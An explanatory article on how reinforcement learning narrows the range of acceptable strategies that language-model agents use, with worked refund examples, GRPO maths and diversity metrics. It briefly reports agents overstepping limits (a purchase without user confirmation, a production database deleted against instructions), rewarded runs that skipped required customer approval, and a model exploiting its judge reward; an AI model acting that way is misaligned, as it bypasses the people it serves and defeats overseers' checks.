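# Loss of strategic variety in AI agents after reinforcement learning, and its cost to oversight

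## What it means for an agent to have several acceptable strategies

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser, or talking to a user, until it reaches an outcome. Many of the tasks people give agents can be done well in more than one way. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RL leaves an agent with several good ways of working or only one. The answer matters to whoever supervises the agent, because an agent that always works the same way may be easier to check but may also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases.

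### A refund request

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes a refund request that illustrates the choice. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces the dialogue. A customer has received two tablets, needs only one, and wants to return the more expensive one for a refund to a credit card. The agent can read the customer's account and orders and record a return in the shop's database.

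The agent could first ask which order and which card the customer means. It could look everything up, state the item, the amount and where the money will go, and wait for confirmation. It could send short progress updates while it works through the customer's four orders. Or it could find the tablet and issue the refund immediately. In *ARC*, Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort the behaviour of such agents into four families close to these.

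A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including what the agent observed and wrote, its tool calls, and the outcome. A *strategy* is a class of trajectories that approach the task in the same way, whatever their wording. If two agents both ask for approval and wait for it before acting, they follow the same strategy, even if one asks curtly and the other writes three polite paragraphs. But two nearly identical trajectories can belong to different strategies if one agent asked before changing the database and the other asked afterwards.

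Telling strategies apart takes judgement, even in tidier fields than customer service. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct mathematical solutions as different approaches if they differ in technique, setup or viewpoint (coordinates rather than classical geometry, for example). Annotators with technical degrees applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators per pair, and agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agent runs add another difficulty because one run can mix strategies. For example, an agent may clarify, then report progress, then confirm.

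### What makes a strategy acceptable

An *acceptable strategy* completes the task and breaks none of its rules. The rules can exclude a strategy that would otherwise work. In the retail policy of *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, an agent must list the details of any cancellation, modification, return or exchange and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the database. τ²-Bench keeps this rule. Issuing a refund without this confirmation is therefore unacceptable, even when the customer wanted that refund. Answering a question about an order's status changes nothing in the database, so once the agent has verified the customer's identity, it can look up the order and reply.

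A refund can violate policy even when the customer has agreed to it. In the LedgerAgent transcript, the agent finds the right tablet, says it will refund 989.70 dollars to the customer's Mastercard, and gets a clear yes. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an analysis of agents that work with little supervision, raises a related concern that a general "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much. A customer who hears only that question has no way to spot a wrong amount or a wrong card.

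Which strategy fits depends mostly on whether details are missing and whether the action can be undone. If the customer's account shows two recent orders containing tablets, an agent that guesses may return the wrong one, so a clarifying question is worth the delay. The question wastes the customer's time if the records already show which order is meant. *When Agents Act Unwatched* places the decisive checkpoint before a purchase, cancellation, refund or other irreversible change, because a refund, once issued, may require compensation if it cannot simply be rolled back. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list recent incidents that include a purchase OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation and a production database that Replit's coding assistant deleted against instructions.

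The rules can still leave several strategies open, and the choice then depends on what the operator values. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cautious workflow that retrieves information and then verifies it, which suits settings where reliability is critical, and a more direct one for settings where delay is a serious problem. In the refund case, the agent must get the customer's yes, but it may ask the customer which tablet cost more or work it out from the order. It may also describe its search as it goes or wait until it has something to confirm.

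*Strategic variety* is how evenly an agent's successful runs are spread across the acceptable strategies. *Narrowing* is a fall in that variety during training. Many papers call any such fall "collapse", but the word fits best when nearly all successful runs use a single strategy. If an agent learns to stop issuing refunds without approval, that does not count as narrowing, because issuing them without approval was never an acceptable strategy.

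Benchmark scores blur this distinction. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well automatic judges evaluate agents, describes how τ-bench grades a run. A program compares the final database state with a known goal state and checks whether the agent told the customer certain required facts, such as a price. Clarifying and inferring can therefore earn the same reward, as they should, but so can a run in which the agent wrote the correct refund without first getting the customer's yes. A researcher who counts every rewarded run as a success will count some rule-breaking strategies as acceptable, unless someone also checks the order of events in the trajectory.

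### How training produces the agent

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model then learns to imitate example trajectories in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and after that it attempts tasks itself in RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a current version of this sequence. In that version, the part of the model that does agentic work gets a short SFT stage to establish the format of responses and tool calls and to seed some reasoning behaviour. Large-scale RL then builds up the abilities themselves, on software engineering, web search, general tool use and other long tasks.

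SFT can also have a larger role. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes another family of agent models, whose developers sampled many trajectories, kept those that scored well, and trained the model to imitate a cleaned selection in which reasoning alternates with action. An agent trained this way may already lean towards the strategies in its examples before RL begins. For the RL stage, the paper defines the model as the policy, meaning the thing that chooses what to do, and everything outside the model's own text generation, including memory and context management, as the environment. RL changes the model, but the software around it may also push the agent towards one strategy, so a study of trained agents has to keep that software fixed.

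Any claim that a stage of training caused narrowing needs a comparison with the *base model*, the model as it stood before that stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers released a checkpoint after each stage, through 15 text tasks, none of them agentic. One branch, which learned from the written reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning at SFT. It lost another 4 points in training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and regained 4 points during RL. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a 62% loss and might well blame RL. A second branch, with broader training data, lost 38 points at SFT, 23 in preference training and 5 during RL.

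### How GRPO scores a run

Much RL on language models uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each run against the others in its group. If run *i* earns reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ runs, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent attempts the tablet refund four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else.

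| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked which tablet the customer meant, got a yes, refunded the gift card | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Worked out the tablet from the order, got a yes, refunded the gift card | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Sent updates while searching, got a yes, refunded the gift card | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Refunded the Mastercard at once | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the numbers in the last column. The three successful runs earn the same credit although they follow different strategies. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem in tasks with several right answers, where a solution earns the same reward whether the model has produced it a thousand times or never before.

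If run 4 had sent the money to the gift card, still without asking, and had given the customer the information the benchmark requires, all four rewards would be 1. Each reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero. The group would then provide no training signal, and the failure to ask would go uncorrected. The signal also disappears when every run fails. ByteDance Seed's *DAPO*, a widely used variant of the method, filters out both kinds of group and keeps only tasks with mixed results.

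*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages larger in groups where nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails. If two of four runs succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, but if only one of sixteen runs fails, that run's advantage is −3.87.

The standard form of GRPO also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, often its own version from the start of RL. This penalty still applies when all the rewards are equal. Some developers leave it out, as Olmo 3's did in the RL stage.

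### From varied text to varied conduct

In the early 2020s, a few researchers noticed that models trained on human feedback gave more uniform text, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the effect systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In this kind of training, people choose between pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model to score well with the reward model. When summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions, the resulting models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models did, but their outputs were substantially less varied, even with a KL penalty. Developers have since moved from fixed sets of human preferences to RL in changing environments, a shift that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys. Tong and colleagues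 study variety in customer service, and Fu and colleagues study it in simulated household chores and box-pushing puzzles, where the differences that matter are in the agent's actions.

People mean at least three things by variety in this literature, and evidence about one does not settle another.

*Variety within a task* is the variation among one model's repeated attempts at the same task. Kirk and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, scoring the diversity of each set, and averaging the scores. In the refund example, an agent shows this variety if it asks for clarification in some runs and works from the records in others. Strategic variety, as defined above, is a form of variety within a task.

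*Variety across tasks* concerns one model on different inputs. Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of a collection with one output per input. Human-feedback training reduced this diversity too, though less than it reduced diversity among outputs for the same input. An agent that always confirms refunds and always answers status questions directly has no variety within either task and some across the two, which may be what the operator of a shop with the τ-bench policy wants. The levels can affect each other during training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents evidence that when RL concentrates a model's answers on mathematics problems it has solved, the model also tries fewer different answers on problems it has not solved.

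*Variety between models* is how much different models differ on the same task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares more than 70 language models on open-ended prompts and finds that they often give strikingly similar responses. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remains after they correct for this. The same objection applies to agents. Any two that handle the tablet refund will look up the same customer and the same order, so that overlap is weak evidence that they share a strategy. Models can also differ from one another even when each is uniform in its own responses. In the puzzles and coding tasks of d'Aliberti and colleagues, different models settled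 on different correct answers, so combining responses from two models covered more solutions than either model alone.

### What oversight costs

Oversight of an agent has three parts. Before release, developers test it on sample tasks. While it is in use, software monitors what it does; for the refund, the software could check the proposed payment against the order record and the shop's policy before the payment goes through. People also review some trajectories, because a monitor flagged them or a customer complained. The *oversight cost* is the amount of testing, monitoring and human review needed to keep undetected failures below a chosen level.

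The chosen level matters as much as the agent's failure rate. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and the managers will tolerate ten undetected errors. Monitors and reviewers together must catch 90 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who pick trajectories at random and recognise every error they see must read about 9,000. If a monitor can flag 500 trajectories that contain those 90 errors, reviewers need to read only those 500.

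How easy it is to build such a monitor depends partly on how the agent behaves from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues rate an agent lower when its action sequences vary, because variation complicates compliance audits, while Fu and colleagues value having different strategies because one may still work when a tool fails. We can't tell from the failure rate alone which consideration matters more. The shop's 100 errors might all be gift-card orders refunded to a credit card, which one rule could catch, or they might be 100 unrelated mistakes.

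## How strategic variety is measured before and after training

To test whether training reduced an agent's strategic variety, a researcher can run the agent many times on the same tasks before and after training, label the strategy used in each successful run, and compare how evenly the runs are spread across strategies. Labelling is slow and people can disagree about the labels, so many studies use measures that a computer can calculate without them. Some of these measures can rise while strategic variety falls.

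### Entropy of tokens and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. *Token entropy* measures how spread out that distribution is. If $\pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability of token $v$, given the task $q$ and the text so far, then

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \, \log \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) averages $H_t$ over sampled responses to estimate a model's entropy, and notes that this average often drops rapidly during RL. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) found that it fell steadily during GRPO training in three model families. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) treat falling entropy as falling diversity in the trajectories a model explores, and argue that developers should monitor and control entropy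 throughout training.

Average token entropy has some value as a measure of strategic variety, because a model with zero entropy at every token can only do one thing. It also takes almost no extra compute to track, since the model already computes the probabilities. But very few tokens decide the strategy. Suppose the refund agent writes 300 tokens and, at just one of them, is equally likely to choose a word that opens a question to the customer or a word that opens a database lookup. That token has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and adds 0.69/300 ≈ 0.002 to the average. If training removes that choice, the agent loses one of its two strategies and the average barely changes.

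An agent can also vary its wording without varying its strategy, for example by learning many ways to phrase the same request for confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in short stories, which are not agent tasks. From the base model to the branch trained on written reasoning, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

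*Action entropy* applies the same formula to the actions open to the agent at one point in a task, such as which tool to call. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this entropy along with a simpler measure, the share of distinct actions in a sampled set. Measuring actions helps by excluding differences in wording, but it can still register variety when the strategy is the same. For example, an agent that looks up a customer's four orders in a random sequence can do so in 24 ways, all of which are the same strategy.

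Failures inflate both kinds of entropy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that standard entropy can be as high for a model that is wrong in many ways as for one with many valid approaches. Its alternative, "effective entropy", measures only the spread of probability over solutions that a checker has verified.

### Counting successes and counting strategies

The most common substitute for a strategy count is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability $P$,

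$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-P)^k$$

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, as a proxy for diversity because a model with several approaches should have more chances on a hard problem. But pass@k doesn't count the strategies a model uses. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) compares training methods on writing database queries from plain-language questions, a task with one response and no agent steps. Two of the resulting models solved almost the same share of questions within 128 attempts, 74.8% and 73.7%, but the first produced an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the second 6.2.

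In mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that GRPO raised a small model's pass@32 from 60% to 64%, while the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

*Distinct@K* counts the strategies directly. d'Aliberti and colleagues use it in ModeBench, their benchmark of tasks with several right answers. If $q_c$ is the share of successful runs that follow strategy $c$, the expected number of different successful strategies in $K$ runs is

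$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$$

Moussa and colleagues call the same quantity *U@k*, for unique correct strategies. They estimate it from a larger pool of $n$ runs, of which $c_s$ succeed with strategy $s$:

$$U@k = \sum_s \left[1 - \binom{n-c_s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the pool include no success with strategy $s$. They also report *effective diversity*, the average score over all pairs of runs. A pair scores zero unless both runs succeeded, in which case its score is how much the two queries differ in structure.

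### How accuracy distorts a count

These counts have a serious defect as a measure of what training changed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs before training, with the successes split equally between two strategies. After training, it succeeds in 90% of its runs, with the successes split 90 to 10.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8, or U@8 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
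| Effective diversity (any two strategies count as fully different) | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| Distinct strategies in 8 successful runs | 1.99 | 1.57 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Effective number of strategies | 2.00 | 1.22 |

Before training, each of the two strategies succeeds in 5% of all runs, so the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in eight runs is $1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$. Adding the unrounded chances for both strategies gives a Distinct@8 of 0.67. After training, the common strategy succeeds in 81% of runs and is almost certain to appear. The rare one succeeds in 9% of runs and appears with probability $1 - 0.91^8 = 0.53$, which raises Distinct@8 to 1.53. The metric has more than doubled even though successes are now much more concentrated in one strategy.

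Distinct@8 is accurate here. The rare strategy has become more frequent in absolute terms, from 5% of runs to 9%, so someone who generates eight attempts and picks one has more working strategies to choose from. Distinct@8 measures how useful repeated attempts are, while narrowing concerns how the successes are divided among strategies.

For that, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose *pairwise correct-mode diversity*, or PCMD, the chance that two successful runs use different strategies:

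$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

The formula no longer includes the success rate $P$. PCMD is 0 when every success follows one strategy and $1 - 1/m$ when successes are spread evenly over $m$ strategies. In the example, it falls from $1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50$ to $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. Ecologists use the same formula, called the Gini–Simpson index, to measure species diversity. A related quantity, $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$, is easier to picture because it is the number of equally common strategies that would produce the same score. By this measure, the agent goes from two strategies to about 1.22.

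To estimate PCMD from a finite set of runs, let $n_m$ be the number of successes with strategy $m$ and $n_+$ the total number of successes:

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_m n_m(n_m-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

Lee and colleagues remove the effect of accuracy in another way. Their coverage measure, *cov@N*, counts the different approaches that appear among a fixed number of correct solutions, rather than a fixed number of attempts. The fourth row of the table shows that cov@8 falls, as PCMD does.

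PCMD is defined only for tasks on which the agent succeeds at least twice. ModeBench treats an average as well supported only if it covers at least 30 such tasks, and a before-and-after comparison needs at least 20 on each side. By default, each side uses its own set of qualifying tasks, so when an agent learns to solve harder problems, they enter its average after training. If hard problems allow fewer strategies, PCMD will then fall even if the agent's strategies haven't narrowed on any single task. Restricting the comparison to tasks that qualify on both sides avoids this, but it excludes the tasks the agent has just learned.

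### Which of the old strategies survive

PCMD could stay at 0.50 while training replaced both of an agent's strategies with two new ones. To detect that, Moussa and colleagues measure *retention*. They take the questions on which the base model finds at least two correct strategies, compute the share of those strategies that the trained model also finds, and average over the questions. With $S_0(x)$ for the base model's correct strategies on question $x$ and $S_m(x)$ for the trained model's,

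$$\text{Ret} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{Q}} \frac{|S_m(x) \cap S_0(x)|}{|S_0(x)|}$$

Retention counts a strategy once, whether the trained model uses it in half its runs or in only one of 128. In the worked example, retention would almost certainly be 100% with 128 runs, because the trained model still uses both strategies.

Chance also lowers the retention figure. A strategy that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 72% chance of appearing in a sample of 128. Even if it appeared in the base model's sample, an unchanged copy would fail to show it in another 128 runs more than a quarter of the time. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for two samples of the base model's runs.

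### Distances between trajectories

Everything so far assumes that someone can sort runs into separate strategies. Fu and colleagues avoid the sorting by describing each trajectory with a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. For household chores in a simulated home, one such *trajectory descriptor* gives the share of the agent's moves that went to each location, and another gives the share of its actions of each of 15 types, such as opening, taking or cleaning. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the list for run $i$ in a group of $G$ runs, the *pairwise* score is the average distance,

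$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert$$

and at evaluation only successful runs enter it.

In one example, an agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet and succeeded in all eight runs. In seven runs it went to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, and in the eighth it went to the toilet instead of the dresser. Each run's descriptor has three entries of 1/3. The descriptors for the two routes differ in the entries for the dresser and the toilet, so they are $\sqrt{1/9 + 1/9} = 0.47$ apart. Of the 28 pairs of runs, seven combine different routes, so the average distance is 0.47 × 7/28 = 0.118. Treating the routes as two strategies gives a PCMD of 7/28, or 0.25. The pairwise score is in effect PCMD with each pair weighted by how different its two runs are.

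The weighting is useful when strategies have no sharp boundaries between them, but its value depends on the descriptor. A list of action shares omits order, so it would be identical for an agent that asks the customer for approval before issuing a refund and one that asks afterwards, although the retail policy forbids the second. For their box-pushing puzzle, Fu and colleagues use a descriptor that counts pairs of consecutive moves, which preserves some of the order. A descriptor for customer service would similarly need to record some of the order of approvals and database changes.

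An average distance can also be high when an agent has only two strategies, provided they are far apart. The *determinant* score puts more weight on duplicates. It starts from a table of similarities between runs, $K_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert^2/10)$, and for $n$ successful runs computes

$$D_{\det} = \det(K + \eta I)^{1/n}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant (0.0001) that keeps the result above zero. A determinant measures the volume that a set of vectors spans, and two identical runs span no more volume than one. The score is therefore high only when the runs differ from one another in many directions. The reported values are a few thousandths. They can rank agents scored in the same way, but nobody can convert them into a number of strategies.

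### Template collapse

An agent can score well on within-task variety and still respond badly to the task it is given. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call one form of this *template collapse*. The agent's written reasoning varies between runs of the same task but hardly depends on which task it is. The paper's plain-language summary compares this to a student who memorises one essay structure and applies it to every question.

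Let $X$ be everything the agent has in front of it before it reasons, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The *conditional entropy* $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the input is fixed. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much of the variety in the reasoning comes from the input, or how much a reader could learn about the task from the reasoning alone. Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks conditional entropy, which stays high in template collapse while mutual information falls towards zero.

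The entropy of an agent's strategies splits the same way. Suppose half of all refund requests lack a detail, and runs succeed whether or not the agent asks a clarifying question. One agent decides at random, with even odds, whether to ask. Another asks whenever a detail is missing and never otherwise. Both ask in half of all runs, so the total entropy is one bit for each. The first agent's bit is all conditional entropy, and its PCMD is 0.50 on every task, while the second's is all mutual information, and its PCMD is zero. Most shops would prefer the second agent. PCMD measures variety within a task, so it has to be read together with a check that the agent's choice follows the circumstances.

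Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute the probability the model assigns to it given each input in a batch, and check whether the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, an agent that used the same template reasoning for every input would match correctly 1.56% of the time. In the main experiments, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on seven tasks, including box-pushing, navigation on slippery ice, web shopping and code. Without countermeasures, the matching score declined well before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high.

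Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. This is good evidence against entropy as an indicator of healthy training. The evidence for mutual information is weaker, because a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. Part of that correlation may also come from a filter that the researchers designed to raise both mutual information and success, since its strength differed between some of the runs.

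Their explanation builds on the fact, described earlier, that in group-based RL a task contributes no training signal when all its runs earn the same reward. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus still apply. These terms push on reasoning in the same way for every task, and they dominate the update when rewards barely vary. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into quarters by how much rewards varied between runs and trained a separate model on each quarter. Success and mutual information both fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least. Filtering out tasks with little reward variation raised the best success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9% with one algorithm, but lowered success on the ice task by 3 points with GRPO. Adjusting the strength of the KL penalty or the entropy bonus mostly changed conditional entropy and left mutual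 information unchanged.

*RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, reports that some runs kept almost perfectly valid output formats while their mutual information was low, so monitoring the format would not have flagged them. However, all of these measurements concern the text of the reasoning. An agent could write boilerplate and still act appropriately, and nobody can tell from mutual information alone how many acceptable strategies it uses.

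### Who labels the strategies

Programs, language models or people assign the strategy labels, and the choice of labeller can reverse a result. In the earlier example, an overly fine labeller might split the agent's more common strategy into two equal halves because of a difference in wording. That split would raise PCMD before training from 0.50 to 0.63 and PCMD after training from 0.18 to 0.59, so the measured drop would shrink from 0.32 to 0.04.

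ModeBench labels strategies with programs, which take little compute and give the same label every time. But its tasks define a strategy differently. In graph colouring, each valid colouring counts as a separate mode, so the strategies are different answers. In linear equations, a mode is the sequence of steps that leads to the one answer. In the Python task, two programs count as the same mode if they return the same numbers on the test inputs, and the average problem has at least 229 modes, compared with about six in graph colouring. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser definitions, most of their findings about training held, but the Python results changed more than the rest. Only some of these tasks measure differences in ways of working, which are what matter for the refund agent.

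Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether two solutions took the same approach. Its judgments matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the two human annotators agreed. Using a second model as the judge led to the same conclusions. Automatic measures that need less compute did much worse. Small changes, such as rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, were enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. These measures usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three.

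A labeller also becomes less trustworthy once the model has been trained to score well with it. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's diversity score as a reward, the model exploited the judge's preferences and did not broaden its approaches. Moussa and colleagues used a language model's strategy labels to guide training, but evaluated the results with a separate program that parses the structure of each query.

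Agent trajectories are easier to label than mathematical solutions in one respect, because the log records the order of events. For example, a program can determine whether the customer said yes before the database changed. A program has more trouble distinguishing a progress update from a request for confirmation, so a model or a person has to judge those messages.

### Which runs count, and how many

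Diversity measured across all runs includes the variety of mistakes, so it can fall because a model makes fewer errors. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice, once over all outputs and once over correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall remained among correct outputs, compared with 38% on short Python problems. Most of the fall on the Python problems therefore came from the removal of errors, which measuring all outputs together would not have shown.

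Results also depend on how a study handles tasks that yield too few successes. ModeBench leaves them out. Fu and colleagues give a group with fewer than two successes a determinant score of zero, so the score again depends partly on accuracy. In the worked example, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 19% chance of two or more successes in eight runs. If groups with fewer than two successes scored zero, its average PCMD would be 0.09 before training and 0.18 after, and narrowing would look like a gain in variety.

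*Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it draws a token. d'Aliberti and colleagues and Moussa and colleagues sampled at 1.0, Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, and Fu and colleagues at 0.4. These differences are large enough to affect measured variety. Suppose the choice between two strategies depends on one token, and the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1.0. At 0.4, the same model would choose them 97% and 3% of the time, and its PCMD would fall from 0.32 to 0.06. Using one temperature before and after training makes a comparison cleaner, but that temperature may not be the one developers recommend for both models. Olmo 3's base model has a recommended temperature of 1.0, for example, but Karouzos and colleagues ran it at 0.6 to match the others.

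The number of runs affects counts much more than PCMD. In ModeBench, quadrupling the runs to 32 per problem changed the PCMD of models trained in the ordinary way by at most 0.01. Distinct@K and U@k grow as runs are added, and the ranking of models can depend on how many runs are counted. The model that Moussa and colleagues trained with their own method matched or beat its base model on U@k only up to 64 runs. Small samples also often miss rare strategies. A strategy that accounts for 10% of successes will be missing from 43% of samples of eight successful runs. Running one trained model more times can't show whether a second training run would have favoured the same strategy. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their training five times for each setting, while Fu and colleagues report one training run for each.

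### Before which stage?

The Olmo 3 checkpoints showed that only a comparison with the SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of RL. Karouzos and colleagues also examined Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RL. These kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning, compared with 38% and 34% for the two branches described earlier.

SFT checkpoints also differ from one another. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three checkpoints with light, moderate and heavy SFT on mathematics, whose token entropies were 0.281, 0.184 and 0.024. RL that starts from the heavily trained checkpoint has little entropy left to remove, so a researcher could easily conclude that RL is harmless. The gap between pass@k and pass@1, another common sign of variety, was 13.7, 15.3 and 11.2 points, so the checkpoint with the highest entropy did not have the largest gap.

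For agents, the choice of baseline is partly forced, because a pretrained model that has never seen a tool call may complete almost no refunds, and PCMD is undefined for a task with fewer than two successes. In that case, the SFT checkpoint is the earliest point where anyone can measure strategic variety, so the comparison leaves out any narrowing that happened during SFT.

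## Why reinforcement learning could favour one strategy among equals

Two strategies that complete a task equally well earn the same reward, so it is not obvious why training would favour either. The usual theoretical explanation is that RL reinforces whatever the agent already does. A more common strategy appears in more of the sampled runs, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still.

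### The feedback loop

The simplest model of this process treats a task as a single choice. The agent either follows one of a few acceptable strategies or fails. Each option $i$ has a score $z_i$, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the expected reward equals the total success rate $P$. Training changes each score in proportion to its effect on $P$. A small increase in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. Adding up these changes over the acceptable strategies gives the push on strategy $i$:

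$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-P)$$

The factor $1-P$ is the advantage of a successful run, its reward minus the average. The factor $p_i$ is there because the agent uses strategy $i$ in that share of its runs. The log of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so for two equally good strategies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (p_i - p_j)(1-P)$$

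The more common strategy moves further ahead. Suppose the refund agent asks the customer which tablet to return in 30% of its runs, works it out from the order in 20%, and fails in the other 50%. The pushes on the two strategies are 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the push on failure is −0.25. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are about 0.363, 0.230 and 0.406. Both strategies have become more common, raising the success rate from 50% to 59%, but the ratio between them has also grown, from 1.50 to 1.58.

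### How far the loop goes

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive a general version of this equation, in which rewards can take any value, and conclude that collapse is inevitable. They argue that once one outcome gets a larger push than the rest, its probability rises, which enlarges the push again, even if its advantage stays constant. The ratio of its probability to that of each other outcome then grows exponentially until it has all the probability. On this view, better exploration can only delay the collapse.

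With a pass-or-fail reward, however, the advantage is $1-P$, which shrinks as the agent improves. In the example, the log-ratio first grows at a rate of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the same 60:40 split, the rate would be about 0.002. If it never failed, the rate would be zero and the split would not change. Sinha and colleagues write that their argument does not need unequal rewards, but the loop runs only if some outcomes earn less than others.

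The narrowing does continue for as long as some failures remain. The failure rate itself falls more and more slowly, so the small pushes keep adding up. For two strategies and one kind of failure, the equations have an exact solution. If $d$ is the gap between the two strategies' shares of all successes, then $d^3/(1-d^2)^2$ stays proportional to $P/(1-P)$ throughout training. Starting from the example gives these figures:

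| Success rate | Split of successes | PCMD | Training time (steps at learning rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60:40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% | 69:31 | 0.43 | about 9 |
| 99% | 83:17 | 0.29 | about 66 |
| 99.9% | 93:7 | 0.13 | about 560 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues state the same long-run result for their benchmark's strategies: in the idealised model, the one that starts ahead eventually takes everything. They add that equal rewards do not in themselves favour this ending, and that the concentration comes from the route that training takes. They also prove that two variants of GRPO follow this same route on average and differ only in speed, so the second and third columns would look the same for both.

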